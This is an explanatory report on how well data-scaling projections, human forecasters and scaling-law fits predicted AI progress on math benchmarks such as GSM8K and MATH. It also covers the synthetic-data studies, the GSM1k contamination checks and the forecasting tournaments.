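Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model, on TinyGSM. They also trained models of the same sizes on TinyGSM alone, without pretraining, the usual first stage of training on general text. The last column gives the scores when a verifier of equal size chose among 48 attempts:

| Parameters | TinyGSM only | Pretraining, then TinyGSM | With a verifier |
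|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 53.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| 350 million | 55.5% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 57.3% | 68.2% | 81.5% |

The smallest model scored 53.1% after training only on TinyGSM. In 2021, the fine-tuned GPT-3 scored between 33% and 35% with 1,400 times as many parameters. In the TinyGSM experiments, pretraining added 10 or 11 points, and a tenfold increase in size added about 5.

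More of the same data would probably not have raised the largest model's score to 80%. Performance rose by 10% when the training data grew from a third of TinyGSM to two thirds, but the final third added very little. GPT-3.5 scored 77.4%, which seemed to limit the score of any model trained on its solutions.

Adding the verifier overcame that limit. As in 2021, the verifier was trained on solutions marked against the human-written answers to the GSM8K training set. No other step used those answers directly. They supplied information that GPT-3.5's unchecked solutions lacked, which helps explain how two small models together could beat GPT-3.5, the larger model that generated their training data.

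More varied training solutions for the verifier again raised the score, from 78.9% when they all came from one stage of the generator's training to 81.5% when they came from three. Liu and colleagues also got a better score when the verifier was the larger model. A 125-million-parameter generator with a 1.3-billion-parameter verifier scored 76.1%, while the reverse arrangement scored 71.7%. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues had found the opposite with GPT-3, getting better results when the generator was larger.

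### How much data a 7-billion-parameter model needed

TinyGSM does not cleanly test the data projection, because its models wrote Python and passed 80% only with 48 attempts per problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) stayed closer to the 2021 conditions in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on solutions in ordinary language and scored one answer per problem.

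GPT-4 Turbo wrote their problems. For each, it started from a GSM8K training problem, invented a new one, tried to solve it and revised it if something was wrong. In one draft, Maria had 80 apple trees and "4 less than a third as many" cherry trees. A third of 80 isn't a whole number, so GPT-4 Turbo changed 80 to 81. It then wrote a step-by-step solution to the final version.

| Training problems | Human-written | Synthetic |
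|---|---|---|
| 940 | 26.7% | 25.9% |
| 1,880 | 32.8% | 31.9% |
| 3,750 | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| 7,500 | 50.2% | 49.5% |
| 960,000 | – | 82.6% |

At equal sizes, the synthetic problems were almost as useful as the human-written ones. The full synthetic set was 128 times as large as the original training set. If each doubling of the data added the same number of points between the last two synthetic scores, the model reached 80% at about 650,000 problems, or 87 times the original number. The early doublings each added between 6 and 10 points and the later ones fewer than 5 on average, so the model may have passed 80% somewhat sooner.

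The extra problems mostly made the model more reliable. After fine-tuning on 7,500 problems, it solved 97.7% of the test problems at least once in 256 attempts, although some of those successes must have been luck. More data hardly changed the share of problems it solved at least once, but greatly increased the share of attempts that were right. Li and colleagues estimated that accuracy on a single step rose from 78.9% with 7,500 problems to 94.2% with 960,000. If errors are independent, that raises the chance of solving a five-step problem from 31% to 74%.

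The same approach worked on MATH. With 480,000 synthetic problems modelled on the MATH training set, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.6% on a sample of 500 test problems, again with one answer per problem. A model small even by 2021 standards had now reached both target scores from that year.

However, the models learned fairly narrow skills. Li and colleagues also found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 22% on a Hungarian high-school exam after training on 480,000 GSM8K-style problems, and 59% after training on the same number of MATH-style problems.

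### Did the data projection do better than the size projection?

Numerically, the projection for training data was far more accurate than the one for model size. It called for a hundredfold increase in data, which is close to what Llama 2 needed, whereas the projected 10^16 parameters is about 1.4 million times the size of the model that scored 82.6%.

Some of that agreement is luck, because Llama 2 had trained on far more text than GPT-3 and started at about 50%, so it had roughly 30 points to gain instead of more than 45. Its starting score also depends on the details of fine-tuning, since Yuan and colleagues got only 41.6% from the same model with the original training set. A weaker model could need much more data. Even with all of TinyGSM, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored only 68.2% with one answer per problem.

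A hundredfold increase wasn't necessary either. Chinchilla had passed 80% with a verifier and only the original 7,500 problems.

Training on the synthetic problems also gave small models part of the ability of GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the solutions and scored 94.8% on GSM8K. A count of 7 billion parameters leaves out this much larger model, which made the training possible. This approach would not have worked in 2021, because the best system scored 55% and no available model could have written hundreds of thousands of reliable solutions. The data projection therefore came true only after larger and better-trained models had solved most of the benchmark in other ways.

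Still, better pretraining doesn't explain all of the improvement. The models that Liu and colleagues trained on TinyGSM alone had no pretraining, and all of them beat the fine-tuned GPT-3 of 2021 by about 20 points. Their results can't show how much of that gain came from the number of problems and how much from GPT-3.5's solutions, since both came in the same dataset.

The projection was least useful for judging how hard the data would be to get. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K. The work, including checks and experiments, cost about $180,000, or $150 per problem. At that rate, 750,000 problems would cost about $112 million. Liu and colleagues put the cost of generating TinyGSM at about $3,600, a rate at which 750,000 problems would cost about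 $220. A reader in 2021 could reasonably have taken "at least two additional orders of magnitude" of data to mean the route was impractical.

### New problems in the old style

Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI commissioned their problems to find out whether high GSM8K scores were real or due to contamination.

Synthetic data could make this contamination worse, because the model that generates the problems may have been trained on the test problems. Liu and colleagues searched TinyGSM for runs of 13 words that also appeared in the test problems, ignoring numbers and punctuation, and found matches in only 22 of about 11 million distinct questions. However, this search misses reworded copies. Li and colleagues checked whether their model predicted the test problems better than new ones of the same type, and it did not.

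Fresh problems are a better test. Human writers wrote every problem in the new set, GSM1k, after seeing three GSM8K problems as examples, and each problem had to take a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem where the answers differed. They also matched the sizes of the answers to those in GSM8K, and kept the set private at first so that no model could train on it.

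Two tests with people suggested that the new set, GSM1k, was about as hard as GSM8K. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 others solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

The first version of the paper, in May 2024, reported drops of up to 13 points on the new problems. The revised version reduced the largest drop to 8. These are some of the revised results:

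| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Xwin-Math 7B, version 1.0 | 55.2% | 49.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 78.8% | 74.8% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% |

The Phi and Mistral models scored lower on the new problems than on GSM8K at almost every size, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. The leading models of the time scored only slightly lower on the new problems, and some scored higher.

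The size of the drop for any one model is uncertain. Llama 3 8B's shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3 with a different prompt. With that prompt, Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, scored 80.7% on GSM8K and 80.0% on GSM1k. So at least one small model could solve about 80% of problems it had certainly never seen.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the TinyGSM models or Li and colleagues' model that scored 82.6%. But they tested the Phi models that TinyGSM built on and an early release of Xwin-Math, the series that includes Li and colleagues' models, and these scored 5 to 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. If the two systems that passed 80% had lost 8 points on GSM1k, they would still have scored about 74%, some 40 points more than the fine-tuned GPT-3, and more than four fifths of the rise since 2021 would remain.

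Contamination doesn't explain the size projection's failure either. Math-Shepherd scored 75.4% on new problems, below the 80% target, but under the 2021 projection even that score would require about 10^15.5 parameters, roughly 400,000 times as many as the model has.

### Why some models fell

Memorised test problems seem to explain part of the drop. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, since a model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned the test a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

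Several models didn't fit the pattern. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although their developers reported that the training data included a few GSM8K test problems. Math-Shepherd fell by 7 points although it gave the test text a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that scored individual reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this second model passed on information about the correct solutions.

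A developer can also inflate a score without any leak, by collecting training data that closely resembles the benchmark or by releasing whichever version of a model does best on it. The first may have happened with the synthetic data that Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues used, since both groups deliberately modelled it on GSM8K.

The results for leading models have two possible explanations. Their developers may have been more careful to remove test problems from the training data, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic and reasoning that memorised answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for only its largest model.

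### Old problems with new stories

By 2026 the question was whether newer models also did worse on altered problems. For *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite the stories in 100 GSM8K problems without changing the numbers or the answers. For example, a problem in which Susan bakes 100 cookies for her 6 nephews and her husband takes 4 can become one in which Mala bakes 100 cupcakes for her 6 cousins and 4 of the cupcakes spoil. People checked every variant before the group used it.

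Across 14 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points on the full set of 685 variants. Singh and colleagues emphasise the 4.0-point drop they found after removing many of the variants that three other models had all solved. When they removed every such variant, the drop grew to 12.0 points. This filtering selects harder problems, so 2.3 points is the better estimate of how much a new story lowers accuracy.

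Combining several changes lowered accuracy further. It fell by 8.3 points when the problems had new names and numbers as well as new stories, and by 13.5 points on rewritten problems from GSM-Plus, an earlier set of GSM8K variants that includes irrelevant sentences and altered calculations. Both figures come from the filtered variants. Some of the changes make a problem harder for anyone. One rewrite adds a step by leaving a shopper with "1% of her money" instead of $11.

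There was also direct evidence of memorisation. In one original problem, the solver has to work out how much water is in a mixture of grape drink and peach drink, where the peach drink is four-sixths water. A faulty rewrite made the peach drink 60% water, which should change the answer from 14 litres to 13.4. Singh and colleagues give Llama 4 Maverick as an example of a model that still answered 14.

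Small models show stronger signs of having been trained on the test problems. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports GSM8K contamination scores for four models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. All four scored far above the 1.3% of Pythia-1.4B, an older model used for comparison, and Falcon3-3B scored highest, at 78.1%. Every score fell to zero after a small change to the wording of the problems. This is good evidence that the models had trained on the original text, but it doesn't show that they need to recognise a problem's wording to solve it.

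Scores on fresh problems are more informative. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that SDAR-Chat, a recent family of open models, scored up to 88.4% on GSM8K and 2–7% lower on GSM1k, a set of new problems. Even with a 7% drop, the best SDAR-Chat model would solve more than 80% of the GSM1k problems.

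## What human forecasters predicted for MATH

Hendrycks and colleagues gave no date for their figure of 10^35 parameters. In August 2021, five months after MATH appeared, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had built the dataset, paid forecasters to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on it by a given day. The system could be of any size and trained by any method. This was harder to predict than extending a curve, because the forecasters had to guess how quickly other people would improve on the methods of 2021.

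### The Hypermind contest

The contest ran on Hypermind, a website where forecasters compete for prizes. It covered MATH and three other benchmarks. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level, and Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise actions in short videos. The fourth, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measures the share of small pictures a model still labels correctly after an attacker alters them to fool it. Each benchmark had a separate question for 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes across the four dates.

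For each date, forecasters gave a probability distribution instead of a single number. Contests like this usually pay by a proper scoring rule, which maximises forecasters' expected winnings when they report the probabilities they believe. A forecaster who gives a narrow range earns more if the result falls inside it and much less if it doesn't.

The rules for MATH let a model write out its working, which the main 2021 test did not allow, and train on anything except the test problems. The model could not use a calculator or run code.

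| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the result. Steinhardt described progress on MATH as "much faster than predicted" in the abstract of a talk later that year, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022). Progress fell short of the forecast only on the robustness benchmark. He found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that safety was improving more slowly than capability. But the shortfall was under four points and within the forecasters' interval, so it is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

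### Much closer than the curve

The forecasters predicted MATH scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Interpolating between the last two predictions gives 40% around the end of 2024. Minerva reached that score in June 2022, about two and a half years earlier.

That is a large error for a four-year forecast, but the forecasters clearly did not rely on the MATH paper's straight-line projection. On that projection, even the 12.7% they expected within a year would take about 50 trillion parameters, and 52% would take more than 10^44. They must have assumed that methods would improve a great deal.

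People closer to the subject thought the forecasters had assumed too much progress. Steinhardt wrote in August 2021 that he wasn't sure the top end of his own range would have included 50%. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record who took part in the contest, also expected slower progress than the crowd did. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them that the dataset was pointless because its problems were far too hard for models.

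Steinhardt did not register a forecast of his own in 2021, so nobody can compare his accuracy with the crowd's. He later guessed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. That is plausible, but it is based on conversations and remarks, and his view of experts improved once he saw formal forecasts.

### Objections to the contest

The forecasters may have done poorly because they had little reason to try hard. Between 60 and 70 people shared the prizes, an average of about $20 each per question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions, which could have made the forecasters' intervals too narrow.

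Lifland's experience suggests that the limit mattered for MMLU but not much for MATH. His MMLU forecast reached the limit, and he later estimated a 40% chance that a wider range would have put the result inside his 90% interval. His MATH forecast had not used all the available width, and he thought it 90% likely that, even with a more flexible tool, the 50.3% result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

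A separate forecast avoids both problems. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Their software let them draw any distribution. They made the same mistake despite the better pay and software. Minerva's 50.3% was at about their 75th percentile, so they had given only about a one-in-four chance to a score that high by 2026.

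Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the questions closed. The best published score before it was 6.9%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The 2022 result is therefore weak evidence of whether the forecasters were too cautious about that year. The result for June 2023 is much more informative. In 2021 the forecasters had predicted 21% for that date, and the score was 69.6%.

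The forecasters could also have been less confident without expecting any particular breakthrough. Researchers had tried only a few models on MATH by mid-2021, and very low early scores can rise quickly once more people work on a problem. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year. This one case is a reason to give high scores on MATH more than a very small probability, though it doesn't make 50% the likely outcome.

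### Adding up gains from each source

After the 2022 results, Steinhardt registered his own forecast for June 2023. He and his research group spent about an hour on it, starting from Minerva's 50.3% and listing ways a developer might improve on that score.

The most room for improvement was in choosing among a model's attempts. Minerva's 62-billion-parameter version could find a sound solution to at least 68% of problems in 256 attempts, but majority voting scored only about 43%. A better way to choose could add up to 25 points, and Steinhardt could easily imagine a gain of 8.

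Steinhardt used rough comparisons to estimate other sources of improvement. PaLM, the model behind Minerva, had been trained on too little text for its size. From published results, he judged that a model with Chinchilla's ratio of training text to size would perform like a PaLM-style model four times as large. Making Minerva 8.7 times larger had added about 7 points, so he estimated that using Chinchilla's ratio would add about 4.

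Not every source would necessarily contribute. If Google or another large organisation tried to improve on Minerva, his median forecast was a total gain of 21 points, which would bring the score to 71%. He put a one-in-four chance on a gain below 14 points and a one-in-five chance on one above 28.

He then checked this estimate against past progress. MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and another year at that pace would give 85%. On other benchmarks, progress had usually slowed after a large early jump. If progress on MATH slowed to 60% of its earlier pace, the result would again be 71%.

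He also estimated the chance that nobody would improve the score. Leading language models had appeared at a rate of about 1.7 a year. If they appear independently at a steady rate, the chance of none in a year is e^−1.7, or 18%. He guessed a rate of 1.1 a year for major work on mathematics, which gives 33%. Multiplying the two chances gives 6%, but he settled on about 12% because a slow year for one would probably be slow for the other, and a new model's developers might not test it on MATH.

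He then moved his forecast slightly towards the 74% median on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. His final median was 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%.

### The audit

The score in June 2023 was 69.6%, which a group at OpenAI had reached by fine-tuning GPT-4. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he reported that this was at the 41st percentile of his distribution. He also went back over his list and estimated what had produced the gain:

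| Source of improvement | Points he had expected, if it happened | Points in his audit |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice among attempts than a majority vote | 8, perhaps 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematical text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better written reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 4 | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More pretraining text for the larger model | not listed | 2 |

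The first row is zero because of the contest rules. The OpenAI group found a better way to choose between attempts, which added about 10 points, but had trained it on data the rules excluded.

Steinhardt had expected the gain in written reasoning to come from better prompts. The OpenAI group instead had the model write solutions to the training problems, kept those that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. The group meant only to teach the model a tidy format, but Steinhardt suspected that this step had also improved accuracy, because another group had raised a model's GSM8K score from 74% to 82% with a similar technique.

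He also had not considered that a new model could be worse in some respects. For example, GPT-4's extra training on mathematics used 1.5 billion tokens, compared with 26 billion for the largest Minerva. And he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more text, which also improves performance.

The audit is partly guesswork, because OpenAI had published too little about GPT-4's training for outsiders to separate these effects. Its estimates add up to 18 points, while the actual gain was 19.3. The forecast was also more accurate for the total than for its parts, because an expected 8-point gain that didn't count happened to be offset by 8 points from a technique he had not foreseen. A long list of possible improvements gives some protection against such errors, since the total can still be sensible when several items are wrong.

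The method would have helped much less in August 2021, before Minerva, because the gains known at that time added up to so little.

Steinhardt's MMLU forecast was also reasonable. His median was 82%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. Hypermind's median was 72.5% when he made his forecast. He publicly called that too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%. GPT-4's score fell far outside Hypermind's final distribution. On MATH, Hypermind did slightly better than Steinhardt, with a narrower range that still contained the result. He ranked Metaculus and himself first overall, but he based this on only two questions.

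### The persuasion tournament

A larger group made predictions about MATH in the same months, as part of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament had 169 participants and ran from June to October 2022, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute. Some participants were domain experts, and others were superforecasters, who had outstanding records on earlier, mostly geopolitical questions. Participants made forecasts, tried to change each other's minds, and then forecast again.

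In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. They were therefore 95% confident that after two more years the record would be less than five points above Minerva's score. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to foresee Minerva, which appeared shortly before the first-round forecasts were due. Some may not have had time to revise. The experts gave much higher forecasts, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva.

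By the final round, the experts' median was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. Steinhardt's median was almost the same, at 80.7%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, which he credits to practice in judging how wide such a range needs to be. By then, at least one participant had cited the Hypermind result as a warning against underestimating progress.

The warning did not help enough. Leading models scored above 90% on MATH in 2024. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

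| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Good forecasters sometimes give a low probability to something that happens. But four surprises in the same direction suggest a shared mistake, even though the outcomes are related because they all depend on better language models.

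The participants were not pessimistic about all technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was about 0.01 million. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which included questions on climate and weapons.

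Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat trend extrapolation. This result is weaker support for fitted curves than it seems, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, which suit both rules. For MATH, predicting no change from 2022 would have given 50.3%, about 40 points too low.

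### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did much better on benchmarks in 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey that asked for the best scores by the end of that year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of its 421 participants:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
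| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, where 1 matches a human expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The FrontierMath forecast looks far more impressive than the 2021 forecast for MATH, but soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that scored about 24%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard submitted their forecasts after that announcement. Most forecasters were therefore predicting a rise to about 40% from 24%, rather than from 2%.

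The participants were also unusual. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, as people with such views might be expected to, but their forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, partly because some assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking. Their revenue forecast was much further off, with a median of $16 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, compared with an actual figure of $30.4 billion.

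Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third, was also too optimistic about most of the benchmarks. In her review of her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), FrontierMath is the only benchmark where she clearly underestimated progress. She had submitted her forecast about a week before o3.

### Whether forecasters still underestimate progress

Forecasts again proved too low in 2026, most clearly in mathematics. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. In August 2025 he had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of his panel. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

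Part of that last jump may come from corrections to the test, since faulty answer keys can lower a good model's score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the developer corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, so scores from before and after are not strictly comparable. But Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 had already failed a year early, on the old version of the test.

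Todd's panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs with more than 300 experts and about 60 superforecasters. In late 2025 its median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That is 5 of 15 problems, and earlier models had already solved 3 between them. The forecast was too low, but two extra problems are weak evidence that progress was five years ahead of it.

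The panel also underestimated the pace of progress on longer software tasks. In spring 2026, it forecast the length of task that a model could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a person would need. Its median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours, but a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

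The largest miss concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous maths questions that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. An AI solution to one of the seven appeared in September 2026. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that its experts were less pessimistic in 2025, giving a 20% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030.

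That number is low partly because of how the question is worded. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, which it won't do until at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, put the chance for 2027 at 2% for this reason and the chance for 2030 at 40%. His 2027 forecast will probably score very well, because the institute cannot accept a solution published in September 2026 until at least September 2028.

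Progress outside mathematics was closer to expectations. In January 2026, Cotra listed five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave about a 20% chance. By mid-August, Planned Obsolescence described mathematics as "well ahead" of her predictions. Several systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Video and event organising were roughly on schedule, and no AI had come close to planning a 100-guest wedding by itself. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

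Forecasters don't always err in the same direction. The Metaculus and Steinhardt forecasts for MATH in 2023 were both a few points too high. An analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, published by Open Philanthropy, showed no overall bias towards over- or underestimating progress, though the result changed when the questions were split by type. The largest errors have been underestimates, and many came shortly before a new method or model changed what was possible, as Minerva did in 2022 and o3 did in 2024.

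Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also assumed that each percentage point was equally hard to gain. If progress follows an S-curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees the first rise and then predicts another two points, from 10% to 12%, will be far too low. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

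## Predicting a large model from smaller ones trained the same way

The forecasters who underestimated progress on MATH had to guess what other people would invent. A company about to train a large model has a narrower problem, because it can first train several small models with the same method and mixture of text, then estimate only how much the larger scale will help. The 2021 projections were also forecasts of this kind, but for models so large that nobody has ever built one to check. Later forecasts extrapolate much less far, and researchers have compared them with the finished models.

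### GPT-4's loss and its HumanEval scores

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023). OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's final loss with this formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Each model in the fit used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data, so memorised text could not improve the result. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without using any results from that run, and the prediction was very close.

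OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, the set of 164 Python problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the automatic tests. The formula concerns the average logarithm of these pass rates over a chosen set of problems:

−mean(ln(pass rate)) = αC^−k

Both α and k are positive, so as compute grows, the left-hand side falls towards zero and the pass rates rise towards 100%. Suppose k is 0.1 and the left-hand side is 1.2 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 30%. A thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the 1.2 by 1000^−0.1, or about 0.5, to give 0.6, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 55%.

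The formula doesn't work if a model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and a single such problem would make the average minus infinity too. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once when given many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The report plots the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

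OpenAI recorded its HumanEval predictions before training finished, which makes them better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But they covered only part of the benchmark, and the problems left out are the ones where small models' results are least useful for predicting a large model's, and where a new model's abilities would matter most. OpenAI also did not publish GPT-4's compute, so outsiders can't repeat the fit.

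### A downward trend that reversed

The same report describes a task, hindsight neglect, for which small models' scores would have given a poor prediction of a large model's score. The task is to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. Lecture slides from LMU, a university in Munich, quote a question in which Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of earning $5. On average he would lose about $819, so he shouldn't play. Even if he plays and wins the $5, the decision was still bad.

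The prompt contains several solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model then gets a question in which a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. The examples are equally consistent with judging a bet by its expected value and judging it by its outcome, but only the first rule gives the right answer to the new question.

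Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse on this task, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Anyone who extended the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it answered nearly all the questions correctly.

OpenAI compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and three older models, including Curie, which Hendrycks and colleagues had fine-tuned on MATH. These were not small versions of GPT-4, so differences in training may explain part of the reversal. That weakens the reversal as an objection to forecasting from small models, but nothing in the older models' scores indicated that the trend would turn.

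### Delphi: an accurate forecast of loss

OpenAI's small models are private, but anyone can test such forecasts with Delphi, a series of models released by Marin, a project that develops language models in the open. A single recipe sets each model's size, amount of training text and training settings according to its compute budget, which ranges from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on about 600 billion tokens.

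Will Held, who led the work, described the results in May 2026 in *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. According to the page for one of the smaller models, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the project published its forecast of the largest model's loss in advance, and it was accurate to within 0.2%. The fit used models with about a three-hundredth of the largest model's compute or less.

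GSM8K was harder to forecast because Delphi models below about 10^21 FLOPs score close to zero on it. Marin therefore first predicted the probability the large model would give to the text of correct solutions, which improves smoothly even when the score doesn't change. It then converted that probability into a score using an S-curve fitted to models from other developers.

The second step loses some of the advantage of a fixed recipe, because it assumes that a Delphi model and, say, a Llama model will solve the same share of problems if they assign the correct solutions equal probability. This is more plausible than assuming the same of models with equal loss on general text, since the probabilities are measured on the task itself. But a model can assign a fairly high probability to a written solution and still make a mistake when writing its own.

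### Giving weak models part of the solution

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to forecast Delphi's GSM8K score without borrowing a curve from other models. They tested each model on 256 of the problems. Every model below 10^22 FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%, while the largest scored 25.9%. The small models' scores contain almost no trend to extend, so the researchers made the problems easier until the small models could solve some of them.

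They did this in three ways, each with an adjustable amount of help:

- **Truncation** puts the beginning of a correct solution in the prompt. The amount of help, H, is the fraction of the solution shown.
- **Masking** puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides randomly chosen words. Here H is the fraction of words left visible.
- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token. A model gives every possible next token a numerical score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The method multiplies the teacher's logits by H and adds them to those of the model under test.

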